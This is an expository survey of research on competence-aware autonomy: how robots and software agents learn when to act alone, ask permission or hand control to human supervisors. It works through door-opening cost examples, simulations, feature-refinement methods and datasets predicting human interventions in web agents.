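The highest level of autonomy that a person allows doesn't always have the lowest expected cost either. Suppose that supervising the robot at the door costs 1, and that the person overrides with probability $q$ and then opens the door at the usual cost of 10. Supervised autonomy then has an expected cost of $1 + (1-q) + 10q = 2 + 9q$. If the same person approves 90% of requests but gets nervous while watching and overrides 40% of attempts, supervision costs 5.6 and asking costs 3.9, so the robot should ask even though it has permission to go ahead.

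### Permission for new levels

A robot that has always asked for approval has no data on how often its supervisor would override it. It has to try supervised autonomy to find out, but trying a new level of autonomy without permission could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore use *gated exploration*. The system occasionally selects a level it already uses or one a single step away, favoring levels with low expected costs. If the level is new, the system asks the person for permission to use it for that action in that state, and adds it to its autonomy profile only if the person agrees.

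If the starting profile contains only levels the person would allow, the system will never use a level they would forbid. Basich and colleagues call this *level-safety*. The proof follows from the rule that the system must get the person's permission before adding a level. The procedure has no step for withdrawing permission, although the planner can choose a lower level if overrides become frequent.

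The main theorem is that level-optimality converges to 100% as feedback accumulates. It depends on several assumptions:

- The person's feedback is consistent and stationary. They usually give the same signal in the same situation, and the probabilities do not drift over time.
- The system keeps collecting feedback on every combination of state and action.
- The person permits every step on some path from the starting levels to the best one.

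Under these conditions, the estimated feedback probabilities approach the true ones by the law of large numbers, so another signal becomes less likely to change which level appears to have the lowest cost. Once the expected benefit of another signal falls below a small threshold everywhere, the system stops exploring and uses the lowest-cost level among those it has permission for. The path of permissions ensures that the best level is among them.

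In the door example, the robot can stop getting feedback while its estimate is wrong. Suppose it starts as if it had already received one approval and one refusal, so it estimates $p$ at 1/2. After three refusals in a row, the estimate is 1/5, which is below the threshold of 2/9, so without exploration the robot will call a person every time and never ask again. If the supervisor in fact approves half of all requests, the first three will all be refused in one case out of eight. The robot then spends 10 per door instead of 7.5 and cannot discover the mistake.

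Ordinary circumstances can stop a robot from progressing through the levels of autonomy. A busy supervisor might be happy for the robot to open doors alone but have no time to watch it. Supervised autonomy lies between verified and unsupervised autonomy, so if the supervisor refuses it, the robot never gets to propose unsupervised autonomy, which would suit them both better.

A system may also never finish its task. The journal version gives the example of a system with a single level that needs the person's approval before every action. If the person always refuses, the system never leaves its starting state. A level at which the person can always complete the action removes this problem, but using it may require a lot of resources.

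The theorem also covers only the distinctions the system can represent. If its model treats push doors and pull doors as one state, it will converge on the best single level for both, which may be a low one. Basich and colleagues acknowledged in a 2020 follow-up that a fixed model makes it hard for the system to work where key features are missing.

### Learning from simulated supervisors

The theorem does not specify how much feedback the system needs, which is the practical question for a human supervisor. For the journal version, Basich and colleagues tested this in two driving simulations. In one, the car had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, and it needed slightly more than 100 feedback signals to become level-optimal in every state it could reach. It did not become level-optimal in the full set of states, because it never visited some of them and so received no feedback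 there.

In the other simulation, of trips around Amherst, Basich and colleagues compared the competence-aware car with one that always drove under supervision. On a fixed route, the competence-aware car's average cost fell well below the supervised car's after fewer than 40 feedback signals. Over 100 random routes, the supervised car kept needing feedback at a steady rate, while the competence-aware car soon needed very little. The supervised car is a weak baseline because it never learns from its overrides. A simple rule that stopped attempting maneuvers after repeated overrides would have been a harder test.

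The penalties in this simulation also favor trying maneuvers under supervision. The person incurs a penalty of 10 for driving manually, 1 for supervising, and another 10 for an override. For a single maneuver, supervised driving therefore has a lower expected penalty than manual driving whenever the chance of an override is below 90%. That threshold is reasonable if overrides always work, but it would be reckless on a road where the driver sometimes reacts too late.

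All the feedback in the journal version's simulations came from programs that followed set rules. For example, the simulated supervisor overrode a right turn when the view was blocked and a pedestrian and at least one other vehicle were present. Basich and colleagues varied how consistently the supervisor followed the rules. A supervisor with a consistency of 0.8 gave the correct signal 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The car eventually became level-optimal in all reachable states with every supervisor they tried, though it needed about twice as many signals from the one at 0.8 as from the more consistent ones.

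One supervisor's consistency started at 0.6, to represent someone who did not yet understand the car, and rose by 0.1 per trip. Learning was almost as fast as with a consistent supervisor, which Basich and colleagues take as evidence that the method can cope with a poor initial understanding. But this supervisor became perfectly consistent by the fifth of 100 trips, so the result is weak evidence about how the method would work with people who take months to learn a machine's limits.

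In these tests too, a program, not a person, unlocked unsupervised driving when the estimated chance of an override fell below 15%. A supervisor who stayed at 0.6 would have overridden about 20% of good maneuvers, because half of the random signals under supervision are overrides. The program would then usually have kept the car from driving unsupervised, no matter how long the car practiced.

The simulations did not really test the middle levels, verified and supervised autonomy. According to the appendix of the journal version, once the system knew the supervisor's feedback, the best level was always either no autonomy or unsupervised autonomy, and the middle levels were useful only for learning. In the door example, if approval is certain, asking costs 3 and opening the door without asking costs 1. If refusal is certain, asking costs 12 and calling a person costs 10. Asking is therefore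 worthwhile in the long run only if the person's answer remains uncertain, or if the robot can't get permission to act alone. The middle levels would probably be useful more often with real supervisors than in these simulations, because real supervisors' answers depend on things the robot cannot observe.

### Supervisors who change

The journal version includes a small amount of data from real people. Two safety drivers supervised a prototype self-driving car, which recorded when they overrode it by braking or accelerating. Basich and colleagues calculated how strongly each of 11 features in the car's model correlated with three kinds of override.

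One feature had nearly the same correlation for both drivers, while others had correlations with opposite signs. Ignoring sign, the strongest correlation was 0.40 for one driver and 0.55 for the other. (The article's text gives a maximum of about 0.4 for both, which does not match its own figures.) Basich and colleagues conclude that no single feedback model fits everyone, and that even experts will leave out features that matter to the person in the car. The first conclusion is better supported. Weak correlations with individual features do not prove that a feature is missing, because a driver may react only to combinations, such as a pedestrian together with a blocked view.

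Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, relaxes several of the original assumptions. It extends the system to handle several operators and feedback that people give in anticipation of the machine's next action. It also covers situations where the system can't determine its state with certainty, which complicates learning because the system can't match an override to a particular state.

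The assumption of stationary feedback is probably the hardest to defend, since people change their behavior as they watch a machine succeed or fail. Basich and colleagues expect the feedback to settle eventually if the machine's abilities stay the same. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, modeled how people's behavior changes. Their participants supervised a simulated robot arm that collected objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot either asked the person to operate the arm or tried alone, in which case the person could interrupt and take over.

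The team scored 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, 1 when it asked, 0 when the person interrupted, and −4 when the robot failed. When obstacles were in the way, the robot succeeded 75% of the time, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth $0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 4 = 1.25$ points on average. Mangalindan and colleagues used data from 33 people to fit a model in which trust is either high or low, and the robot has to infer which from what happens. For the difficult objects, the estimates lead to these expected scores:

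| Trust | Chance that the person lets the robot try | Expected score from trying | Score from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 94% | 1.18 | 1 |
| Low | 43% | 0.54 | 1 |
| Average over the data | 82% | 1.02 | 1 |

A planner that uses only the average never asks, because 1.02 is more than 1. A planner that tracks trust asks about a difficult object unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. In a second experiment, 18 new participants worked with both planners. The median score was 84 with the planner that tracked trust and 69 with the other.

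Trust responded to the robot's behavior in plausible ways. A failure with an easy object turned high trust into low trust 71% of the time. Success with a difficult object restored low trust 64% of the time, and asking for help with one restored it 13% of the time. The possibility of asking for help now to avoid interruptions later seems to have had little influence on the policy. The planner's threshold between trying and asking is almost exactly 0.725, the probability at which the two have the same expected score for the next object alone. The improvement probably came from better prediction of the next interruption.

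Mangalindan and colleagues excluded six of the 39 people in the first experiment and two of the 20 in the second, for reasons such as checking their phones or not following instructions. A deployed robot has to work with such supervisors too, and the model's low-trust estimates are already its least certain. A companion paper, *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), partly addresses this problem by adding the supervisor's engagement in a second task to the model.

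### From planned routes to learned requests

A competence-aware system needs a list of states and a reasonably accurate domain model, and a robot exploring unfamiliar ground has neither. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network on records of 134 simulated exploration runs, supplemented with interventions from a model of human operators. At each moment the robot either continues or alerts its operator, who can place a waypoint to guide it. The network estimates the long-run reward of each choice. During training, the network also predicted how much progress the robot would make alone and after an intervention, so that it would learn features relevant to both.

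The researchers then had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a real four-legged robot outdoors while also checking the objects it detected. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions, in random order:

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
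| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The fixed rules triggered an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Under the learned policy, the robot covered about 14% more ground with 37% fewer alerts, and participants reported a lower workload. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the sessions.

This is stronger evidence than any of the competence-aware simulations, because real people decided whether to respond and how to help. But it doesn't isolate the contribution of planning, since the fixed rules also lacked any prediction of whether help would work. Jiang and colleagues came closer to isolating it in simulation, where they tested a simpler policy that used the same two predictions and asked for help when expected progress without help was low and expected progress with help was high enough. The full policy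 explored about 6% more than the simpler one, with both expert and novice operators. With experts, the simpler policy already explored about 10% more than the fixed rules, so most of the benefit over those rules may be available without planning ahead, at least for expert operators.

### Permissions for software agents

Language-model agents face the same choices, but often without anything as explicit as an autonomy profile. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that users tend to specify the result they want much more clearly than the decisions an agent is allowed to make. For example, someone who asks an agent to research flights may expect to choose the flight themselves.

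*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a planner whose actions resemble those of a competence-aware system. Each action includes a mode (stay silent, ask, assist or act), and the planner penalizes interruptions and questions. Feedback updates the agent's beliefs but not its permissions. Basich and colleagues similarly separate the feedback profile from the autonomy profile, so the system never treats predicted approval as actual approval.

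*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) applies a version of gated exploration to individual skills. An agent starts by observing, then drafts work that a person reviews in full, then submits work for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. To move beyond the drafting stage, it needs explicit human authorization and a rate of human corrections that is both low and lower than three review periods earlier. It moves down automatically if corrections become too frequent or its inputs too unfamiliar. Automatic demotion is a sensible addition to the original scheme, because a supervisor who has stopped watching is unlikely to withdraw permission in time.

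If a company applied the promotion rule literally, an agent that has never needed a correction would never advance, because it cannot improve on its earlier rate. Weber and Taneja also recognize that a correction rate may be low because the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, so they recommend occasionally planting test cases to check whether the reviewer is paying attention. Their pilot used another language model to score answers to 40 to 60 prompts per condition and did not test the rules for promotion and demotion.

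## Finding the features that explain human feedback

A competence-aware system can learn everything its model allows and still rely on people more than it needs to. Suppose that half the doors on a campus are light and half are heavy, and that the supervisor always lets the delivery robot open the light ones and never the heavy ones. If the robot's model records only that a door is closed, the supervisor's consistent feedback looks random, because the same request in the same state is approved half the time. More feedback will only make the robot more confident that the chance of approval is 50%.

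The robot therefore converges on a single level of autonomy for all closed doors. If its only options are to ask or to call someone, it always asks, even though asking is unnecessary when the door is light and doesn't help when it is heavy.

Designers may leave such features out because they make no difference to what the machine can do. Basich and colleagues give the example of a car waiting behind a parked truck for oncoming traffic to pass. The vehicles queuing behind the car don't affect whether it can overtake safely, so its designers have no reason to represent them in the planner. But the person in the car may feel pressure from the queue and take over.

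Adding every available feature to the model is impractical because each yes-or-no feature can double the number of states. Ten of them could turn one closed-door state into 1,024. Planning would slow down, and most of the new states would have no feedback. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich and colleagues, 2020 workshop paper) therefore proposed that the system start with a small model and add a feature only when it cannot predict feedback without it. *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2021) developed the method.

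### The search for a missing feature

The method assumes that the person's feedback is *ε-consistent*, meaning that whenever the system takes the same action in the same situation, the person gives the same signal with probability at least ε. The situation must be the same in every respect the person considers, including those the system doesn't represent.

A state is *indiscriminate* if the system cannot predict the feedback on some action there with enough confidence. Formally, there is at least one action $a$ in the state $s$ for which every feedback signal $\sigma$ satisfies

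$$\lambda(\sigma \mid s,a) \le 1-\delta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the feedback profile and $1-\delta$ is the required confidence. The closed door is indiscriminate at any required confidence of 50% or more, because approval and disapproval each have a probability of 50%.

A *discriminator* is a feature or set of features that the system can sense but does not yet use for planning, and that would improve its predictions of feedback by at least a chosen amount. In the closed-door example, door size is a discriminator.

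The published value of δ appears to be a mistake. Both papers set it to 0.95, so a state would be indiscriminate only if every signal had a probability of 5% or less. This is impossible with four signals, because their probabilities must add up to 100%. The value is also outside the papers' range for δ, which is 0.05 to 0.75 for four signals and a supervisor with an ε of 0.95. The journal version keeps the range but gives no value for δ. Basich and colleagues may have meant a required confidence of 95%, which would put δ at 0.05, the bottom of the range.

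Each round of the search has six steps:

1. The system lists its indiscriminate states, leaving out those with too little data, and picks one at random.
2. It sets aside a quarter of its stored feedback for testing.
3. It ranks the unused features by how much they reveal about the feedback in that state.
4. For each of the leading candidates, it trains a new feedback profile that includes the candidate.
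5. It compares the new profiles on the feedback it set aside and selects the best.
6. If the best profile beats the current one by a large enough margin, the system adds the feature to its states and makes a new plan.

Step 1 has a data requirement because a state can look unpredictable by chance. A supervisor who gives the correct signal 95% of the time still has about a 10% chance of approving one of two identical requests and refusing the other. The same supervisor has about a one in 16,000 chance of approving five of ten identical requests and refusing the other five, so that result would be far stronger evidence of a missing feature. The 2020 version required 30 examples. The 2021 version calculates how likely a consistent supervisor would be to give the observed feedback, and treats the state as indiscriminate only if that probability is low.

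In step 5, Basich and colleagues compare profiles by their Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. Unlike accuracy, the coefficient can't be high for a predictor that always gives the most common answer. In the earlier table of 1,000 doors, a robot that never asked for help would score 0 by convention, while the classifier would score about 0.54 despite its lower accuracy.

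The 2021 version adds a feature only if the new coefficient is above 0.5 and at least 0.05 higher than the old one. The journal version accepts any positive coefficient but requires an improvement of 0.2. A stricter rule keeps out more irrelevant features, but Basich and colleagues acknowledge that it may also keep out a feature that matters in only a few states.

Some features explain the feedback only in combination. One simulated driver in the journal version takes over at intersections when it is both rainy and dark, so neither the weather nor the time of day is enough alone. The system can test sets of features, but the number of possible sets grows quickly with their size. Ten unused features form 45 pairs and 120 triples. Basich and colleagues suggest starting with small sets and trying larger ones until the system finds a discriminator.

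The search uses feedback the system already has, so it adds no work for the supervisor. The system also doesn't change its domain model. This is safe if the model is correct wherever the supervisor allows autonomy, and if the supervisor prevents every action the system can't perform. But if the supervisor approves every door, including heavy ones that damage the robot, the feedback is perfectly predictable, so the search never starts and the robot never learns that door size matters.

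### When the search ends

Basich and colleagues prove that, after some point, no indiscriminate states remain. Like the convergence theorem, this result assumes that feedback is consistent and keeps arriving for every combination of state and action. It also assumes that the system can sense every feature the person uses.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some state stayed indiscriminate forever. Since the person is consistent, the model must lack a feature the person uses, and by assumption the system can sense that feature. With enough data, the feature would improve the predictions, so the system would add it. The system can add features only a limited number of times, because the list of features is finite.

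The assumption about sensing is the most demanding. A robot that cannot detect black ice will never add it to its model, even if the supervisor consistently refuses icy paths. It may use a substitute, such as the time of day, but Basich and colleagues warn that this can cause problems where the correlation doesn't hold. For example, early morning might predict ice well in January but poorly in June.

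Even when the theorem holds, it guarantees only that feedback will become predictable. If a supervisor refuses everything, for example, there are no indiscriminate states, but the system has no autonomy.

Basich and colleagues also argue that adding a feature never makes a predictable state unpredictable, because a state that the feature divides no longer exists. But the states that replace it can be unpredictable. For example, suppose the supervisor approves 96% of requests at closed doors. If 90% of these doors are wooden, with an approval rate of 99%, and the rest are glass, with a rate of 69%, then adding door material as a feature creates an unpredictable state for glass doors. This helps the system because it can now search for what distinguishes one glass door from another.

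The example also shows that the method can miss rare situations that always call for a person. If glass doors made up 4% of the total and the supervisor refused every one of them, the approval rate could still be 96%. With a required confidence of 95%, the robot would not begin a search and would treat the refusals as noise. These rare situations may be the ones a designer most wants the system to recognize.

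### What a new feature is worth

The base model's door costs show how much the robot gains by learning about size. Opening a door costs the robot 1, asking costs 2, and having a person open the door costs 10. As before, the robot calls a person after a refusal.

| | Light door | Heavy door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot doesn't know the size and asks at every door | 3 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Robot knows the size and asks only at light doors | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
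| Robot knows the size and opens light doors unsupervised | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

Knowing a door's size first saves an average of 1, because the robot stops asking about heavy doors. It saves another 1 if the supervisor lets the robot open light doors without asking. The supervisor probably wouldn't give that permission for all closed doors, since half are heavy. Once the model includes size, the robot can request permission for light doors only.

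A feature can also improve predictions without lowering the robot's average cost. Suppose the supervisor approves 90% of requests at wooden doors and 50% at metal ones, and the two are equally common. Asking has a lower expected cost than calling a person whenever the chance of approval is above about 22%, so the robot should ask at both kinds of door. Its average cost is 5.7 whether or not it can tell them apart.

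The same feature becomes valuable if the robot can avoid the door by taking a second route that adds 5 to the travel cost, because better prediction can then change the route. Without the feature, the expected cost of any door is 5.7, so the robot always takes the detour. If its map includes the material of each door, it can go through the wooden doors at a cost of 3.9 and take the detour only around the metal ones. This lowers the average cost from 5 to 4.45.

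The search, however, scores a feature by how much it improves prediction, so it could enlarge the model with a feature that never changes a decision. Basich and colleagues mention that designers could set the required improvement according to the value of the information, which would help, but their experiments use a fixed margin.

### Deliveries on a simulated campus

In the workshop paper, Basich and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot that delivered packages on a campus. At first, the robot's model included only the traffic at each crosswalk and whether each door was open. The simulated supervisor's signals also depended on the visibility at the crosswalk, the size of the door and whether it opened by pushing or pulling. In 5% of cases, the signal was random.

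The robot could also sense two features that the supervisor ignored, door color and whether a street was one-way. Basich and colleagues used these as decoys. In one building, the color of a door matched its size exactly, and whether a street was one-way matched the visibility at all but one crosswalk.

In one experiment, the start and destination changed with every delivery. The robot became nearly 100% level-optimal, both across all states and in the states it visited. It added the features the supervisor used and neither of the decoy features.

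In a second experiment, the robot repeated the same delivery and never learned that visibility mattered. Its route had only one crosswalk, where visibility never changed, so visibility could not explain any variation in the feedback, and the robot didn't need the feature on that route. It would have been unprepared for a new route, but it still did better than a standard competence-aware system, which can't add features. The standard system stayed below 40% level-optimality in the states it visited, more than 40 percentage points behind, despite receiving over 100 more feedback signals.

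The 2021 study used the same kind of campus, with 200 deliveries between random rooms. Basich and colleagues also made the supervisor sensitive to pedestrian traffic. The robot could not sense traffic directly, so it used the time of day as a substitute. It recovered all four missing features: door size, opening mechanism, visibility and time of day.

Level-optimality across all states reached roughly 100%, but it started at about 93% because most states contain no obstacle and the robot was allowed to act alone in those from the beginning. The figure for visited states, which ended above 90%, is probably a better guide to what the robot learned. The standard system barely improved on either measure and kept needing feedback at a constant rate, while the refined system's need for feedback had started to level off by the 200th delivery.

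The study describes a robot choosing from only six unused features, four of which were correct. This is a weak test of whether the method can ignore irrelevant information, since a real robot's cameras and other sensors could supply thousands of candidates. Basich and colleagues had already acknowledged in the workshop paper that their features were few and highly abstract, and they proposed using neural networks to find discriminators directly in sensor data.

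The study also compared the planner's predicted cost for each delivery with the robot's actual cost. The error fell close to zero for the refined system but remained large throughout for the standard system.

Repeated requests may explain part of the standard system's error, since a planner that predicts a 50% success rate for them will underestimate the cost of a heavy door.

The paper concludes that better prediction of human involvement improved the system's "competence, reliability, and overall performance". The evidence for reliability is mainly that the system forecast costs accurately. An accurate forecast helps someone scheduling deliveries, for example, but it doesn't show that the system fails less often. The experiment could hardly have measured failures, because it assumed that the supervisor would prevent any action the robot could not perform.

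### A physical robot and three simulated drivers

Basich and colleagues also ran the method on a TurtleBot3, a small mobile robot, in a layout with several doors. The supervisor approved push doors and refused pull doors. The robot's model initially treated all doors alike, so the robot took the shortest route and had to ask a person to open a pull door.

After adding door type to its model, the robot avoided that door and went through a push door. It then tried to open another pull door, because it did not yet have enough feedback to tell whether the supervisor objected to all pull doors or only to the one it had encountered. The supervisor refused, and the robot asked for help. Later it took a longer route with only push doors and needed no help.

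The three routes illustrate that even after finding the right feature, the robot still needs feedback to learn what the feature implies. The test used a single robot in a small layout with one missing feature, so it is evidence that the method can run on a physical machine but gives little indication of how much help it would save in a real building.

For the journal version, Basich and colleagues returned to the two driving simulations. The car could sense features such as the weather, the time of day and whether another vehicle was behind it, but its planner did not use them at first. A simulated driver called Cautious took over in bad weather. A second, called Conscientious, took over when the car was holding up the vehicle behind, and a third, called Rushed, took over when the car waited too long.

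When the car had to pass an obstacle, the refined system reached 100% or nearly 100% level-optimality in the states it visited with all three drivers, after fewer than 50 feedback signals. In the navigation simulation, which used only Cautious and Conscientious, the system added only features that the drivers actually used. Without refinement, the obstacle-passing car often ended up under full human control because it could not predict when the driver would take over. It then received no more feedback, so it had no way to learn that it could have driven itself in some of those situations.

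The simulated drivers followed rules based on features on the car's list, so the search could explain their feedback, apart from a little random noise. A real driver might take over for reasons not on the list, such as an argument with a passenger or a bad night's sleep.

The method also learns what the driver reacts to, which may not be what makes driving dangerous. The weather had no effect on the simulated car's abilities, so Cautious's takeovers because of snow were unnecessary. A refined car would still learn to hand over control in snow. It would then meet Basich and colleagues' definition of operating at its competence, even though it could do more.

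### Asking the person what is missing

The search can only choose among features that the system already senses. Researchers who study robot arms have tried to involve the person more directly, by having the robot learn what a person wants from demonstrations of a task or from physical corrections such as a push on the arm.

The robot first has to recognize that it lacks a feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) estimates how well the features in the robot's model explain each correction. If none of them explains it, the person is probably reacting to something the model leaves out.

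The robot can then ask the person to teach the feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, had people guide the arm from positions where the feature was strong to positions where it was weak, for example from directly above a laptop to the far side of the table. In experiments with a physical arm and a user study in simulation, this method needed less data and generalized better than inferring the missing feature from demonstrations of the whole task. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also covers features the robot already has that no longer work in a new environment.

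Human behavior can be inconsistent for another reason, even when the robot's model contains the right features. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person who demonstrates how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person keeps the cup upright every time, but the distance to the laptop varies. The distance may not matter to them, or they may have been concentrating on the cup, and the demonstrations alone cannot show which.

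In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot compares the variation in each feature with simulated examples in which that feature did or did not influence the behavior. It then names the features the person may have neglected and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, the robot learned people's preferences more accurately with these targeted requests than with random requests or none.

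Demonstrations are hard work, so a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the person choose between possible behaviors instead. The robot asks about the poorly taught features and explains which ones the person should consider. In simulation, when the robot could ask only a few questions, targeting them this way gave results up to 30.8% better than a standard method. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each helped, and they worked better together.

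A delivery robot could similarly ask its supervisor why some doors are acceptable and others are not. Unlike the refinement method, this would make extra work for the supervisor, but one answer might replace dozens of refusals. The answer could also reveal a rare exception that the search would treat as noise.

The robot would still need to connect the answer to its model. Merker and colleagues start from a given list of candidate features, so their robot can't ask about anything missing from the list. Language models might help extend the list. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses language models to condense the reasons people give for their choices into a few named dimensions, each with a low and a high end. A language model could probably identify "weight" as a feature from a supervisor's complaints about heavy doors, but the robot would have to estimate how heavy a door is before touching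 it.

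## Predicting how different people intervene

A delivery robot may have a morning supervisor who approves almost every request to go through a door and an afternoon supervisor who refuses almost every one. If the robot's model doesn't include who is on duty, their combined feedback looks like one person answering at random, and no feature of the doors will explain the variation in their answers.

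### An expert and an apprentice

The original competence-aware system plans for a single supervisor whose behavior doesn't change. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) adds each operator's condition to the planner's state, such as whether they are busy, tired or on a poor connection. It also adds shared circumstances, such as the weather and how many other vehicles need help. The chance of approval, the penalty for using the operator's time and the likely result of a takeover can all depend on this information.

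The planner also predicts how the operators' conditions will change, partly in response to what the machine does. For example, a vehicle that enters a hazardous area may trigger a notification that gets an operator's attention. The planner can therefore try to have the vehicle reach a difficult spot when the right person is available. The new model also drops the assumption that a person can always rescue the system.

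Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that can go to either of two destinations, one worth 100 and the other 10. The route to the more valuable one crosses ice next to water. An expert operator can drive the robot over the ice. If an apprentice or the robot itself tries, the robot will probably end up in the water. At the start of each run, the operator on duty is equally likely to be an expert or an apprentice.

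The contextual planner checks who is on duty. With an expert, the robot drives itself over the normal ground and hands over control for the ice. With an apprentice, it goes to the second destination. The planner earns 55 on average, before travel and labor costs.

The original planner can't distinguish the two operators, so it learns that "the operator" crosses the ice successfully about half the time. It always sends the robot to the second destination and earns 10. A 50% chance of earning 100 is worth 50, so attempting the crossing is worth less than 10 only if the penalty for falling into the water is more than 80. In the example, the robot is forbidden to enter the water, which amounts to a very large penalty.

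An earlier type of planner also accounts for who is on duty, but it plans separate routes for each operator and the robot, then chooses who should drive. Because the robot's own best route leads to the second destination, this planner has to give the expert control sooner than necessary to reach the first. It earns the same reward but uses more of the expert's time.

### Drones and delivery vehicles

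In Mahmud and colleagues' first simulation, a drone had to photograph four locations. The operator usually took better pictures than the drone, but was also helping other drones and could be available, partly available or busy. All the planners in this comparison were given the system's true competence, so the table shows the effect of planning without learning.

| Planner | Task reward | Human cost | Total |
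|---|---|---|---|
| Operator does everything | 262.5 | 240.8 | 21.7 |
| Chooses an operator, ignores human cost | 285.8 | 178.4 | 107.4 |
| Original competence-aware system | 260.0 | 143.7 | 116.0 |
| Chooses an operator, counts human cost | 227.8 | 52.4 | 174.9 |
| Contextual competence-aware system | 212.6 | 24.4 | 188.2 |

The contextual system has the highest total in the table despite having the lowest task reward, because it used much less of the operator's time. Its advantage therefore depends on how heavily the total weights human cost. If that weight were less than about 40% of its current value, the original system's behavior would have scored higher, although the contextual planner would then have made a different plan.

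In a separate test of learning, the contextual system reached 100% level-optimality. The original system reached 78% and stopped improving its average reward after about 500 runs.

The second simulation involved a delivery vehicle with two remote operators. The local operator had a stable connection but could be busy with other vehicles. The other was always available but had an unreliable connection and could help with fewer things. The contextual system had the lowest average cost on all eight test routes. Its cost was 1% to 19% lower than the original system's and 1% to 8% lower than that of the best alternative on each route.

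When the weather and time of day stayed the same, the original system also learned to operate at its competence, though more slowly. When they varied, its level-optimality fluctuated and fell as low as 70%. It also requested help from the operators about twice as often as the contextual system.

These simulations favor the contextual system because it could observe the operators' conditions perfectly. Mahmud and colleagues argue that a company can reasonably collect this information when a team of remote operators supports a fleet. That seems right for who is logged in, who is busy and how good the connection is, but fatigue is harder to observe. Trust has to be inferred from what the person does, as in Mangalindan and colleagues' experiments with a robot arm.

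The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten operators with three possible conditions each have 59,049 joint conditions, so a large support center would need a simpler model, perhaps one that tracks only the operator assigned to each vehicle.

### Four styles of working with a web agent

Mahmud and colleagues wrote their operators' habits into the simulation. Guo and colleagues built a dataset, CowCorpus, from their 400 recorded web sessions to find out how real people differ. An earlier CowCorpus model card lists 2,748 agent actions and 1,476 human actions.

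The agent was CowPilot (Huq, Ou and colleagues, 2025), a Chrome extension that highlights each action it proposes, such as a click, before carrying it out. The user can let it proceed, pause it or take over, as often as they like. Each of the 20 participants did ten set tasks and ten of their own, including shopping, scheduling and writing emails. A few used their own tasks to test whether they could get the agent to do something harmful.

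People stepped in to correct errors, to impose a preference or to help the agent past an obstacle. The agent struggled with dropdown menus, changing page layouts and captchas (puzzles that websites use to block bots), and sometimes a page failed to load properly. People also took over before anything had gone wrong, especially if an earlier error had forced them to repeat a task.

The dataset leaves out part of the evidence for this last group. Participants could try each task up to three times, but Guo and colleagues kept only the attempt the participant chose. If someone took over on the third attempt because the first two had failed, a model would be trained on the takeover without the failures that explain it.

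Guo and colleagues grouped the participants by how often they intervened, how much they did each time, when in the task they stepped in, and whether they gave control back.

| Style | How often they step in | When | Do they give control back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | – | – |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Usually |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Seldom |

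An agent could use these styles both to predict an intervention and to decide what to do after it. A collaborative user who corrects a search filter probably expects the agent to continue. A takeover user who steps in near the end probably wants to finish the purchase alone, so an agent that resumed would get in the way.

It's less clear that there are exactly four styles. Guo and colleagues used k-means clustering, which divides people into as many groups as the researcher chooses, and they chose four. With 20 people, the groups average five members each. They report that the patterns are consistent across tasks, but a stronger test would be to assign each person a style from half of their sessions and check whether the other half gives the same style.

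A person's style of intervening may also change with practice. Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that people move from approving each step to watching and interrupting as they gain experience. A user who is hands-on in their first week might be collaborative a month later, so an agent would have to keep updating its estimate of their style.

### Eight interventions out of 37

Guo and colleagues trained two models with publicly available weights, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, to predict interventions step by step. The models received each page as a screenshot and a text description. The training set had 1,247 steps and the test set had 251. Both excluded the hands-off users, whose sessions contained no interventions.

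People intervened at 37 of the 251 test steps, or about 15%. This is a *class imbalance*, where one answer is much more common than the other. Like the robot that never asked for help with doors, a program that always predicts "no intervention" has high accuracy, in this case 85.3%.

The F1 score is more informative here because it ignores the steps where a model correctly predicts nothing. It combines precision and recall:

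$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The counts in this table follow from the published precision and recall. The last column is Guo and colleagues' own measure of timing.

| Model | Interventions caught (of 37) | False alarms (of 214) | Accuracy | F1 | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
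| Always predicts an intervention | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% | 0.198 | 0.147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 68.1% | 0.286 | 0.262 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.302 | 0.303 |

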